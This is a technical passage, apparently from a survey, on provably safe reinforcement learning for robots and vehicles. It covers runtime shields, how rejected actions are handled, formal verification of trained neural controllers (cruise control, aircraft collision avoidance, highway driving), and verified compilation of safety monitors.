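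This argument does not depend on how the algorithm chooses or learns. The theorem also extends to a finished policy extracted from training, provided engineers supply a known-safe fallback.

### Safe cars that fell behind

Fulton and Platzer tested the method in 2018 on simulated cruise control, where a car has to follow another without hitting it or losing it. The state was the gap between the cars and its rate of change. The car could always brake, but the monitor let it accelerate towards the car ahead only if the gap was large enough.

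Fulton and Platzer trained the policies with Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated future reward for each action in each state and updates an entry after the controller tries that action. They then ran each policy from 12,848 starting states, leaving out states from which even full braking would end in a crash.

| Training steps | Method | Crashed | Fell behind | Steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
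| 1,000 | With monitors | 0 | 12,559 | 289 |
| 1,000 | Plain Q-learning | 10,644 | 2,162 | 42 |
| 10,000 | With monitors | 0 | 12,538 | 310 |
| 10,000 | Plain Q-learning | 10,462 | 2,291 | 95 |
| 100,000 | With monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| 100,000 | Plain Q-learning | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

The theorem already predicts no crashes, so the zero crash counts mainly confirm that the implementation is correct. The baseline is also weak, since plain Q-learning hardly improved with 100 times as much training.

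Even after 100,000 steps, 96% of the runs with monitors ended with the car losing its leader. The proof does not prevent this because, as Fulton and Platzer note, a controller that always increases the gap would satisfy the verified model. Whether the car learns to follow its leader depends on the reward and the learning algorithm, and 1,000 steps are very few for learning this. With three actions in each of 12,848 states, the table has about 38,500 entries, and 1,000 steps can update fewer than 3% of them.

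Fulton and Platzer take the higher number of steady runs as a sign that the monitors make learning more efficient, and say that this deserves further study. The evidence for greater efficiency is thin. Of the runs that did not crash after 10,000 steps, 4.0% held a steady distance with plain Q-learning and 2.4% with the monitors. This comparison is rough, because plain Q-learning probably survived mostly from the easier starting states. But it suggests that the monitors mostly replaced crashes with falling behind, and did much less to help the car learn to follow.

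### Learning from camera images

Justified Speculative Control needs exact positions and speeds, which a simulator can provide but a camera cannot. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) extends the approach to images. Its method, Verifiably Safe Reinforcement Learning (VSRL), adds an object detector, a neural network that finds the positions of objects in an image.

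The detector only has to find objects that matter for safety. Hunt and colleagues trained it on many artificial scenes, which they made by combining one picture of each such object with one background. The policy receives the whole image, so it can also learn from things the detector ignores.

The safety proof assumes that every detected position is within a distance ε of the true one. As with the imperfect sensors described earlier, this error adds to the required distance. With ε = 0.5 m, the vehicle in the braking example, travelling at 10 m/s, needs 17.85 m of detected free road before it may accelerate. If the camera has to locate both the vehicle and the obstacle, the two errors can add up, which raises the required distance to 18.35 m.

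The bound does not cover speed. If the vehicle calculated its speed from two images taken half a second apart, errors of 0.5 m in opposite directions would put the result off by 2 m/s. A wheel sensor would be a better source.

When the policy proposes an action, the controller monitor tests it using the detected positions. If the monitor rejects the action, the program picks a safe substitute uniformly at random. The learning algorithm then receives the next image and the reward that the substitute earned. Hunt and colleagues prefer random substitutes because, with a fixed one, the algorithm could not distinguish an unsafe proposal from the safe action that replaces it, so training would not steer the policy away from unsafe proposals.

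The safety theorem uses the same induction as before. It assumes that the detector respects its error bound, that the robot starts in a safe state, that safe actions always lead to a state with another safe action, and that the models of the controller and the plant include everything the real system can do. Because the last assumption applies to detected positions, the plant model must also allow for apparent motion caused by detector error. For example, if the error changes from +0.5 to −0.5 m between two images, a fixed obstacle seems to move by a metre.

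### Convergence to the best safe policy

Hunt and colleagues prove that if a learning algorithm converges to the policy with the highest reward when no actions are blocked, it converges to the safe policy with the highest reward when the VSRL check blocks actions.

The proof compares the original environment with one that has the check built in. A policy that proposes only safe actions behaves identically in both, and one that also proposes unsafe actions behaves, in the checked environment, like some safe policy in the original. Suppose the braking vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s with 16 m of free road, and its policy accelerates fully with probability 60%, brakes with 30% and holds its speed with 10%. The monitor rejects the acceleration and the program divides its 60% equally between the other two actions, so the vehicle brakes with probability 60% and holds its speed with 40%. Policies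 in the checked environment can therefore earn exactly the rewards that safe policies can earn in the original, and the best of them behaves like the best safe policy.

The theorem doesn't bound how long learning takes, and deep reinforcement learning often has no guarantee of convergence. "Safe" here means accepted by the monitor, so an overly cautious monitor lowers the best reward the policy can reach.

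Hunt and colleagues compared VSRL with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. VSRL used the same algorithm with the check added. These are the medians of at least four runs:

| Environment | Final reward, PPO | Final reward, VSRL | Unsafe actions, PPO | Unsafe actions, VSRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting Xs and avoiding Os | 10.5 | 10.5 | 7,500 | 0 |
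| Cruise control | 529 | 967 | 13,983 | 0 |
| Reaching a goal past obstacles | 0.233 | 0.228 | 3,733 | 0 |
| Cleaning up messes | −0.25 | −0.225 | 3,819 | 0 |

The check raised the reward substantially only in cruise control, where a safe policy can also earn the most. In the two tasks with obstacles, neither version learned to do the job well. In the cleaning task, the robot can exploit the reward by hitting an obstacle, which turns into new messes that earn a reward when cleaned up. VSRL prevents this without changing the reward.

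All four environments were simple drawings in which objects are easy to detect. The experiment shows that a proof about positions can protect a policy that learns from pixels, but it gives little idea of how large ε would be on a real street.

### What to do with a rejected action

Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three ways to stop a robot from taking unsafe actions. Masking removes them before the policy chooses, as in Justified Speculative Control. Replacement substitutes another action for a rejected one, as in VSRL, and projection changes the rejected action to the closest safe one. Suppose the vehicle is again travelling at 10 m/s with 16 m of road ahead, and the monitor accepts anything from full braking to an acceleration of 0.87 m/s². Without the monitor, the policy would choose to accelerate at 2 m/s².

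| Method | What the vehicle does | What the method needs |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement by the fallback | Brakes at 5 m/s² | One action known to be safe |
| Replacement by a random safe action | Anything from braking at 5 m/s² to accelerating at 0.87 m/s² | A way to sample safe actions |
| Projection | Accelerates at 0.87 m/s² | A solver for the closest safe action |
| Masking | Whatever the policy picks from the safe range | The whole set of safe actions |

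Masking is easy when there are only a few actions, because a ModelPlex formula takes little enough computation to test each of them. Könighofer and colleagues note in their 2025 article that PPO and deep Q-learning already have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions. These typically scale up the probabilities of the remaining actions in proportion. In the earlier example, the vehicle would brake with probability 75% and hold its speed with probability 25%, rather than 60% and 40%. Hunt and colleagues warn that this may interfere with training, because the program no longer samples from the distribution it learned.

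For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues rescale the policy's whole output range to fit the safe range. For example, an output of 0 m/s² could make the vehicle brake at 0.81 m/s². With several control inputs, their formula requires the safe actions to form a box, which they often do not.

Projection changes the proposal as little as possible, but it can turn different proposals into the same action. Proposals of 1, 1.5 and 2 m/s² all become 0.87 m/s² and earn the same reward, so the reward gives the learning algorithm no information about which was closest to being safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this action aliasing.

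In 2023, Krasowski and colleagues compared the methods on balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each. All three methods prevented every safety violation. On the quadrotor, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned the highest average reward and intervened least often. Projection sometimes failed because small numerical errors left the optimisation problem without a solution. It also kept the quadrotor close to the edge of the safe set, where few safe actions remained for the next step.

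Both tasks are small, and Krasowski and colleagues call for tests on harder ones. But their benchmark has remained the reference, and *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites it for the claim that replacement performs best.

### What the learning algorithm should record

When the monitor replaces an action, the learning algorithm has to record either the action the policy proposed or the one the robot carried out. Krasowski and colleagues tested four options. In the example, the policy proposes 2 m/s² and the fallback brakes at 5 m/s² instead.

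| Option | Recorded action | Recorded reward |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Accelerate at 2 m/s² | The reward for braking |
| Penalty | Accelerate at 2 m/s² | The reward for braking, minus a penalty |
| Safe action | Brake at 5 m/s² | The reward for braking |
| Both | One record of each of the last two kinds | As above |

The penalty worked best for replacement and projection, and on average training with it even beat training without any safety check. In theory, the best safe policy remains the best under the penalty, because a policy that proposes only safe actions never incurs it. Krasowski and colleagues caution that in practice some tasks may need careful tuning, and that the policy might learn to avoid the penalty at the expense of the task.

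Recording the safe action helped with projection but made replacement worse. Könighofer and colleagues nevertheless recommend tying the reward to the action that the shield chose, since that action produced the reward. The effect depends largely on the learning algorithm. PPO assumes that its data come from the current policy, but that policy may almost never have proposed a substitute such as full braking. Algorithms that learn from data from older or different policies can use such records more easily. For PPO with replacement, recording the proposed action with a penalty worked better in the benchmark.

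Some newer work leaves the penalty out. *FAITH* (2026) trains a policy through a safety filter, a program that corrects unsafe actions, with no safety term in the reward. The policy learns to adapt to the corrections from their effects during training. FAITH trains the filter at the same time, but Könighofer and colleagues point out that convergence results require the corrections to stay fixed.

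### Shielded robot learning since 2025

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) strengthens the convergence result. It covers perfect filters, which leave an action unchanged whenever the robot could still stay safe forever afterwards. A policy trained and deployed with such a filter can, in the limit, earn as much reward as the best safe policy. The braking vehicle's guard for arbitrary accelerations meets this standard, because no vehicle that breaks the invariant can stop in time.

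The experiments used a simulated car and two filters. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by a learned braking policy, and accepted the action only if the car could come to a stop. It allowed no violations in five runs per task. The other used a neural network to estimate safety, and allowed some violations, though fewer than occurred without a filter. With either filter, the final reward matched or exceeded that of the unfiltered methods. Training was much faster with the simulating filter when the car had to circle quickly inside a wall, but not when it had to drive to a goal, because the direct route was often safe anyway.

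Real legged robots are harder. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot to play a game in which an attacker tries to get past a defender to a line. The robot loses if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Its policy receives 62 measurements and controls 12 joints. The safety filter was also trained by reinforcement learning and has not been proved safe. In ten trials in each role against a human, the robot achieved its aim 70% of the time. It stayed safe in 80% of trials as attacker and 90% as defender, mostly better than the methods without a filter. A 20% failure rate would be unacceptable for a proved envelope, but nobody has proved one for a robot like this playing such a game.

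### When the policy depends on the shield

A policy trained behind a monitor can earn a good reward and still be dangerous when the monitor is removed. As an extreme case, suppose the braking vehicle starts at 10 m/s, 30 m from the obstacle, and its policy always proposes full acceleration. With the monitor and full braking as the fallback, the vehicle speeds up to 12 m/s, brakes, speeds up again, and after six seconds is stopped 5 cm short of the obstacle. The monitor has rejected seven of the policy's 12 proposals. Without the monitor, the vehicle hits the obstacle after 2.4 seconds at almost 15 m/s.

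The reward curve may not show this. The sign is a rejection rate that stays high after the reward has levelled off, which engineers can see only if they log the proposed actions as well as the executed ones. Masking produces no rejections, so they should instead log how much probability the network would give to the blocked actions. They can also run the policy in a simulator with the shield off and count the crashes.

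Adding a shield only after training causes the opposite problem. When Wu and colleagues added their filter to policies trained without it, the share of safe simulated games between two equal robots rose by up to 22 percentage points, but win rates changed by at most 7. The policies kept proposing unsafe actions, and the constant corrections disrupted their play. Oh and colleagues call the resulting back and forth between policy and filter "chattering". Both groups therefore use the same filter in training and in deployment.

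### When the envelope is too cautious

An envelope that forbids too much can keep the policy from learning more rewarding behavior. Könighofer and colleagues showed this with a simulated drone that delivers a package on a windy day. A shield that allowed no risk forced the drone to fly all the way around a building, which lowered its final reward. Shields that allowed a 3% or 5% risk of a collision within 20 steps let the drone fly between the buildings. With these shields, it learned faster and received more reward than with the strict shield or no shield.

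*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) reports a more extreme case with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The shield intervened at every step. The robot stayed safe and earned the full 1,000 points for staying upright, but the learned policy had no influence on the robot's actions. On one task of balancing a pole on a cart, the same method was always safe but earned only 30.7 points. A method that allowed occasional failures earned 152 points and was safe 98% of the time.

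An overly cautious envelope also produces a high rejection rate, but the monitor then rejects even mild proposals from the beginning. Feeding the monitor random actions in typical states helps tell the two problems apart. If it rejects nearly all of them, the problem is the envelope rather than the policy. With masking, the equivalent sign is a very short list of allowed actions.

Recording the free road at each rejection also helps. If an engineer assumed braking of 3 m/s² for a vehicle that can brake at 5 m/s², the monitor would start rejecting full acceleration at 10 m/s with 25.4 m of road left instead of 17.35 m. The cruise-control experiment shows why a low rejection rate is not enough either. A car that always brakes never has a proposal rejected, so the log also needs a measure of whether the robot is performing its task.

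### When the detector exceeds its error bound

A wrong position estimate is more dangerous than a cautious envelope because the monitor may accept an unsafe action. Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s with 16.5 m of free road, but the detector reports 18 m. With ε = 0.5 m the monitor requires 17.85 m, so it allows full acceleration. Half a second later the vehicle has 11.25 m left but needs 12.1 m to stop. The detector may also miss an obstacle, and then there is no position to apply ε to.

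If a crash follows a series of accepted actions in the log, and the proof and monitor are both correct, then one of the theorem's assumptions was false. It could be the bound ε on the error in detected positions. A simulator provides the true positions, so engineers can compare them with the detected ones throughout training and count how often the error exceeds ε.

On a real robot, sudden jumps in the measured distance are the best clue that the detector is wrong. When the vehicle accelerates from 10 m/s for half a second, the measured distance to a fixed obstacle should shrink by 5.25 m, give or take at most 1 m for detector error. A larger discrepancy means that the detector has exceeded its error bound or the vehicle has moved unexpectedly. A model monitor with suitable tolerances would flag this, but VSRL uses only the controller monitor. Even a model monitor can miss an error that stays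 the same from one image to the next, and detecting such an error requires a second sensor.

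## Checking a trained network against the monitor condition before deployment

After training, the network is a fixed function that engineers can analyze. If they prove that its action satisfies the monitor condition in every state of the invariant, the controller monitor would never reject an action, and the robot can run without that monitor. The proof covers only the network's actions, so the robot still needs a runtime check that its brakes and the road behave as described in the plant model.

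Such a proof can rule out mistakes that tests easily miss. Suppose the braking vehicle's policy accelerates at 2 m/s² whenever the free road in metres is at least twice the speed in metres per second, and otherwise brakes fully. Tests at speeds between 1 and 12 m/s would find nothing wrong. At 10 m/s, for example, the vehicle accelerates only with 20 m or more ahead, and the guard requires 17.35 m. But at 20 m/s it accelerates with 40 m ahead, although the guard requires 54.35 m. Half a second later it needs 44.1 m to stop and has 29.75 m. The rule also fails below 0.28 m/s. For example, a vehicle standing at the line would accelerate across it.

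### The VerSAILLE query

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, introduced a method for this called VerSAILLE. It takes a proved control envelope, its loop invariant and the controller monitor from ModelPlex. A network verifier then searches for a state that satisfies

`Inv ∧ ¬Monitor`

with the network's output as the proposed action. For the policy above, a speed of 20 m/s with 40 m of road is such a state. The vehicle could still just stop, so the invariant holds, but the monitor would reject the acceleration.

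If the verifier proves that the formula is unsatisfiable, no such state exists, and the network's action passes the monitor in every state of the invariant. Each cycle then preserves the invariant, so the vehicle is safe for unbounded time by the same induction as for training behind the monitor. The verifier only has to examine single decisions, however long the vehicle runs.

Teuber and colleagues formalize this argument by describing the network as a hybrid program that assigns arbitrary values to the outputs and then discards every run in which those values differ from what the network computes. Every action of this program is also an action of the envelope, so the safety proof for `Ctrl` also applies to the network.

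The search leaves out states where the invariant is false. A vehicle 5 m from the line at 10 m/s will cross it whatever the network does, and the proof shows the vehicle never reaches that state.

A network is usually reliable only in the range of values it saw in training, so VerSAILLE also lets engineers restrict the search to that range. The model discards every run that leaves the range, so if the range ends at 20 m/s, the proof does not cover a vehicle that rolls downhill at 21 m/s. The runtime check must include this limit, along with the part of the model monitor that compares the measured motion with the plant.

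VerSAILLE also treats the network's arithmetic as exact, while real processors round. In *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) found that an envelope from the earlier work, for cruise control with continuous accelerations, is not robust to output errors. The braking vehicle has the same weakness. When the free road exactly equals the stopping distance, only braking at the full 5 m/s² preserves the invariant, so an output of 4.999 m/s² breaks it. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert modified the cruise-control envelope, verified the network for all errors up to a bound, and generated code whose rounding errors stay within that bound.

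### How this differs from verifying the whole loop

Many verifiers for neural controllers analyse the network and the robot together, computing reachable sets up to a fixed horizon. Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Vancomycert* that the approximation errors compound from step to step, so these verifiers cannot provide unbounded-time guarantees.

Teuber and colleagues tried four of these closed-loop tools on a cruise controller, in several configurations each, using only 0.009% of the states that their own tool, N³V, had verified. Only one of the four reached a result, and it took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds, a single control cycle. N³V took 124 seconds to verify the full set of states for unbounded time.

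The comparison is a little unfair to the closed-loop tools, because N³V started from an envelope and an invariant that people had already found and proved, and closed-loop tools need neither. They can also check that a robot reaches its goal, whereas VerSAILLE proves only safety.

Closed-loop verifiers are still improving. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) call scalability the central obstacle to closed-loop verification. Verifiers scale better when they examine only the network, partly because they can compute bounds for many cases in parallel on graphics processors. Akinwande and colleagues apply the same techniques to the closed loop and report significant improvements over earlier tools, but their guarantee still covers only a fixed time horizon.

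### How Mosaic handles nonlinear conditions

Standard network verifiers accept only linear conditions in a fixed form, but the braking vehicle's guard contains the square of the speed, and monitor conditions can combine "and" and "or" in any order. Teuber and colleagues therefore developed Mosaic, which breaks a complicated query into simple ones that an existing verifier can handle, and implemented it as N³V.

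Mosaic first approximates each curve with straight segments. For speeds v between 0 and 20 m/s, a single segment would require 0.35 + 2.7v metres of road before the vehicle could accelerate. This is always enough, but at 10 m/s it is 27.35 m when 17.35 m would suffice. Two segments that meet at 10 m/s reduce the largest error from 10 m to 2.5 m.

Next, Mosaic divides the input space into non-overlapping regions. For each region, it collects all the unsafe outputs in one query so that the verifier does not analyse the same part of the input space repeatedly. For one of the aircraft networks described below, Mosaic needed about 19,000 queries, whereas a simple expansion of the formula could have produced 39 trillion combinations of conditions.

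The approximation can cause false counterexamples. With the single segment, the verifier would report a counterexample when the example policy accelerates at 10 m/s with 20 m of road, although this is safe. A network built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, is a linear formula as long as the same units are active. To remove false counterexamples, Mosaic finds the region around each counterexample where this formula applies and checks the original nonlinear condition there exactly. It would discard the case at 10 m/s and keep the one at 20 m/s with 40 m of road.

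This exact check has only as many variables as the network has inputs, regardless of the number of units in the network. Teuber and colleagues prove that Mosaic reports a network as unsafe if and only if a real counterexample exists. They also gave the entire cruise-control problem to six general-purpose solvers, and all six failed by running out of memory, exceeding the 12-hour limit or returning "unknown".

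### Cruise control in minutes

The cruise-control networks have two inputs, the distance to the car ahead and the relative speed. Teuber and colleagues trained one with 128 ReLU units and one with 256, and later retrained the larger one. The table gives N³V's running times in seconds on a laptop processor. A higher setting means a finer approximation.

| Approximation setting | 128 units | 256 units | 256 units, retrained |
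|---|---|---|---|
| No approximation | 65 | 228 | 277 |
| 1 | 47 | 87 | 124 |
| 2 | 53 | 300 | 70 |
| 3 | 92 | 139 | 102 |

A finer approximation does not reliably save time, probably because it also creates more queries.

The larger network was unsafe for about 3% of its inputs, and some of these led to crashes in simulation. Teuber and colleagues retrained it twice, starting about 13% of the training runs in the regions where N³V had found counterexamples. The retrained network was safe everywhere except at very small distances, so it still needs a small shield that can switch to emergency braking there. The benchmark is also unrealistic for a car, since its acceleration and braking limits are both 100, twenty times the example vehicle's braking value.

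### Collision avoidance between aircraft

A harder test used networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft by climbing or descending. Other researchers had built them for a simplified version of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration is developing. Each network has 270 ReLU units in six layers of 45 and picks one of nine advisories. The previous advisory determines which network applies. Teuber and colleagues could reuse an envelope for this problem that already had a proof in dL.

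They considered an intruder in level flight, at most 8,000 ft above or below, with 6 to 40 seconds left before a possible near-collision.

| Previous advisory | Result | Total time (hours) | Counterexample regions | Time to the first one (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 | – | – |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 | – | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 | 0.04 |
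| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 | 0.08 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 | 0.97 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 | 0.36 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 | 1.39 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 | 0.53 |

In one counterexample, the pilot is climbing on the system's advice when the network switches the advisory to a descent. A near-collision follows six seconds later, although a different advisory would have prevented it.

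The proof for "do not climb" needed the exact filtering because the linear approximation alone left false counterexamples. Both positive results leave out the advisory "clear of conflict", and a partial search found counterexamples in both cases when the intruder was also climbing or descending. The number of regions does not indicate how often a pilot would meet one.

Teuber and colleagues also trained a network to steer a simulated airship around obstacles in gusty wind. The airship flew for 30,000 time steps without a crash, but N³V found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the network's input space. The simulator drew gusts uniformly at random, so dangerous sequences of gusts almost never occurred in testing.

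### A highway car that passed its tests

In 2025, Prebet and colleagues applied the method to a public challenge in which a neural network drives a car on a simulated highway. Their dL model has two cars in a single lane. The other car may brake or accelerate within its limits at any moment. The controlled car reacts at least every T seconds, and its braking force may be anywhere between a guaranteed minimum and a maximum.

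When the controlled car is behind, the invariant requires that the cars would not touch if both braked to a stop, the front car as hard as possible and the rear car only at its guaranteed minimum. If both travel at 10 m/s, and the front car brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car at 5 m/s², they stop after 6.25 m and 10 m, so the gap must be more than 3.75 m. KeYmaera X checked the main safety proof for this case in about 15 seconds.

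The network has three outputs, and the largest determines whether the car brakes, keeps its speed or accelerates. Prebet and colleagues derived a monitor condition for these outputs and enforced it at runtime either by replacing rejected actions with braking or by masking. Each result comes from 1,000 simulated drives that started inside the invariant, and the full set of results is in their conference slides.

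| Behaviour of the car ahead | Network alone | Replacement by braking | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The simulator's normal driver | Reward 17.63, no crashes | Reward 16.72, no crashes | Reward 17.63, no crashes |
| Emergency braking | Reward 5.44, crashes in 99.6% | Reward 16.47, no crashes | Reward 16.47, no crashes |

The network had a perfect record in normal traffic, and masking did not reduce its performance there, but it crashed almost every time the car ahead braked hard.

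In 3.6 hours, the verifier N³V found 14,917 counterexample regions for this network, which has two layers of 256 units. Simulations starting from these regions produced 538 crashes even with the normal driver, and braking would have prevented all of them. With an emergency-braking car ahead, the simulations produced 3,593 crashes.

Prebet and colleagues then trained a much smaller network, with two layers of 16 units, in traffic where the other cars often braked hard. It completed 1,000 drives behind an emergency-braking car without a crash. Verification for up to five cars took 1.9 hours and still found 11,059 counterexample regions. Neither network passed. The study is evidence that verification finds faults and that a shield can make a faulty network usable, but it does not show that training can produce a highway controller that needs no shield.

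#### The gap between the model and the simulator

Some of the faults came from the simulator, highway-env, which differed from the challenge's written specification. In the specification, the "brake" action always slows a moving car, but the simulator's default setting made it lower the car's target speed by 5 m/s. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would get a new target of 15 m/s and speed up. Prebet and colleagues changed this setting and trained new networks before verifying anything.

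The simulated drivers caused another mismatch. They follow a model developed to study traffic jams and rarely brake hard, so the first network had little chance to learn how to respond to hard braking. The simulator also always gave the car its maximum braking power, although the specification allows less.

Full braking did not prevent 221 of the smaller network's crashes, which seemed to contradict the proof. These crashes came from the simulator, which moves cars in small time steps instead of solving the differential equations, so its results depend on the step length. In a simple version of this method, which keeps the speed constant during each step, the example vehicle needs 10.5 m to stop from 10 m/s with steps of 0.1 s and 10.05 m with steps of 0.01 s, while the exact distance is 10 m. With shorter steps, the crashes under full braking disappeared, but almost all of those caused by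 the network remained.

Because of the mismatch, the full model monitor would have found a discrepancy in most states and switched off the shield's masking, so Prebet and colleagues checked only whether the car was still inside the invariant. The absence of crashes with masking is therefore a test result that the safety theorem does not strictly cover. They conclude that highway-env is not a reliable basis for training safe car controllers, but acknowledge that in other projects the model could be wrong instead.

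### How far the method scales

In the worst case, Mosaic's running time doubles with each additional ReLU unit and grows doubly exponentially with the number of inputs. In practice it is much faster, but the largest network in these studies, the highway network, has only 512 units. Some verifiers handle hundreds of thousands of units, but they only check how the network behaves under small changes around one particular input, while a safety proof has to cover the whole range of inputs.

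The network's inputs must also be quantities in the dL model, such as distance and speed. A camera image supplies thousands of inputs, and no formula describes which images correspond to 15 m of free road. For a network that takes images, using a separate object detector and a runtime monitor is more practical.

Newer work suggests that this limit is partly due to the tools. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) replaces general-purpose solvers with linear bounds and handles much larger networks. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains how to state barrier and stability conditions for a leading network verifier. Both papers concern neural certificates rather than envelopes proved in dL, but Mosaic can use any complete verifier for linear conditions, so it benefits when these verifiers get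 faster.

The same division of work succeeds with other software. Sirman and colleagues verified a network that chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. They proved in Rocq, a general-purpose proof assistant, that the drug's concentration in the blood never exceeds a safe limit, however many doses follow, if the peak effect of each dose is no larger than the margin left below the limit. This condition is linear in the dose, so an ordinary verifier could check it for a network with 192 hidden units. They did not evaluate how well the network treats patients. Rocq also accepts the verifier's answer without a proof, so a bug in the verifier could invalidate the result.

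For some robots, the envelope itself is difficult to prove. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) reports that the drone's motion was too complex for tools that give unbounded-time guarantees, including KeYmaera X. The researchers had to choose between checking the network without the full dynamics and checking the flight over a limited time.

### When a runtime shield is the better choice

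A shield is the only practical choice while the policy is still learning, because every update voids the proof about the network. It also suits robots whose makers update the policy often. Without one, they can reuse the dL proof and the query after retraining, but they have to run the network verifier again, which takes minutes for the cruise controller and hours for the aircraft networks. If the verifier finds a counterexample, they have to retrain again, and the next network may also fail.

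Large networks and networks that take images as input need a shield too. A network that is safe almost everywhere, like the retrained cruise controller, also needs one, but its shield only has to act in the remaining region.

Prebet and colleagues see an advantage in verifying the network when an application has no obvious fallback or has continuous actions. A verified network also needs no runtime corrections, which can disrupt a policy if they are constant, as the experiments with legged robots showed. Saving computing time is rarely a good reason to verify the network instead of monitoring it at runtime. The braking vehicle's controller monitor takes so little computation that removing it would make no noticeable difference.

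Running the verifier once on the finished network is worthwhile if the network is small enough, even when a shield stays in place. The highway controller had no crashes in 1,000 ordinary drives, so its developers would have had no reason to suspect how much it depended on other drivers not braking.

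## Running the monitor on a robot

A monitor condition is a formula about exact numbers, but the program that checks it on a robot rounds its results, and the compiler can introduce errors. The sensor readings are also slightly wrong and slightly old, and the brakes take time to respond. Any of these can cause a collision even if the formula is correct. Proofs can rule out errors in arithmetic and compilation, but engineers have to measure delay, braking and sensor error on the robot itself.

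### From the formula to machine code

Arithmetic errors can be large. Many robot computers use 32-bit integers, which go up to 2,147,483,647. Suppose a program stores speeds in millimetres per second and calculates the stopping distance (v + AT)²/2B for a vehicle that would reach 47 m/s by the end of the cycle. The square of 47,000 is 2,209,000,000, which exceeds the limit and on most processors wraps around to −2,085,967,296. The program then uses a stopping distance of −209 m instead of 221 m, and allows the vehicle to accelerate towards an obstacle right in front of it.

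Bohrer and colleagues built VeriPhy in 2018 to exclude such errors. It turns a proved dL model into a program for the robot's processor in six steps:

1. KeYmaera X checks the safety proof of the model.
2. ModelPlex derives the controller monitor and the model monitor.
3. VeriPhy wraps the untrusted controller in a control loop, the sandbox, and proves in dL that this loop is safe.
4. It replaces the exact numbers with intervals whose ends are 32-bit integers.
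5. It writes the sandbox as a program in CakeML, a language whose compiler has a correctness proof.
6. The CakeML compiler produces machine code, for example for ARM processors.

In each cycle, the sandbox runs one monitor before the movement and the other after it. If the movement fails the second check, the loop ends and recovery code takes over, with no proof that it will work. The sandbox's safety proof requires the fallback to pass the controller monitor in every state that satisfies the invariant.

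The sandbox brakes when a comparison is too close to decide, as with the interval arithmetic in ModelPlex. An overflow becomes infinity instead of a negative number, so the vehicle at 47 m/s would also brake. An undecided comparison in the model monitor counts as a violation.

The proofs for these steps show that every run of the machine code matches a run of the CakeML program, which in turn matches a run of the sandbox with intervals. Each of those sandbox runs corresponds to one with exact numbers, and the dL proof shows that all runs with exact numbers are safe. If the trusted parts work correctly, the robot therefore stays safe until the loop reports a model violation or the program runs out of memory.

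No single theorem prover covered all of this, so Bohrer and colleagues used KeYmaera X for the sandbox, Isabelle/HOL for the intervals and HOL4 for the CakeML program. To connect the first two, they wrote a program that rechecks KeYmaera X proofs, and they proved in Isabelle/HOL that it accepts only correct ones. Rechecking the proof for a small robot took 6.5 seconds.

### What remains trusted

The chain still depends on several things without a proof:

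- The cores of Isabelle/HOL and HOL4, about 12,000 lines of well-tested code, and some definitions that people translated by hand from one to the other.
- The parser that reads the exported proofs.
- The solver for real arithmetic, whose answers the proof checker accepts.
- The separation of memory between the untrusted controller and the sandbox.
- The drivers that read the sensors and operate the motors, which users write themselves.
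- The processor and the rest of the hardware.

Separating memory is especially important for a learned policy, because neural networks run on large, unverified software libraries, and a bug there could overwrite the monitor's data. It is safer to run the network in a separate process or on a separate computer. The network can also hang, and while the sandbox waits for its answer, it neither checks anything nor brakes. The code that calls the network therefore needs a time limit, after which it returns the fallback action.

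In *HELIX*, Zaliva, Zakowski and colleagues (2026) instead used ordinary floating-point numbers and aimed for fast code. Their example is the ground-robot passive-safety condition described earlier. They calculated how far rounding could shift each side of the comparison and added the two errors to get a safety margin of about 10⁻¹² m, far smaller than an atom. With this margin, the program never returns "safe" when the exact formula gives "unsafe".

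The error calculation holds only for certain input ranges, such as speeds up to 20 m/s and control cycles between 0.01 and 0.1 seconds. The example vehicle has a half-second cycle, so engineers would have to repeat the analysis for it. HELIX's proof also stops at LLVM IR, a low-level language that another compiler turns into machine code, whereas VeriPhy's proof covers that last step.

### When a control cycle takes too long

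Delay can do far more damage than rounding. Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s with 17.5 m of free road. For T = 0.5 s the guard requires 17.35 m, so the monitor accepts full acceleration. But the computer is busy and makes its next decision 0.7 s later. By then the vehicle has covered 7.49 m and is moving at 11.4 m/s. It needs 13 m to stop but has only 10 m left, so it reaches the end of the free road at about 5.5 m/s. With T = 0.7 s, the guard would have required 20.5 m, and the monitor would have rejected the acceleration.

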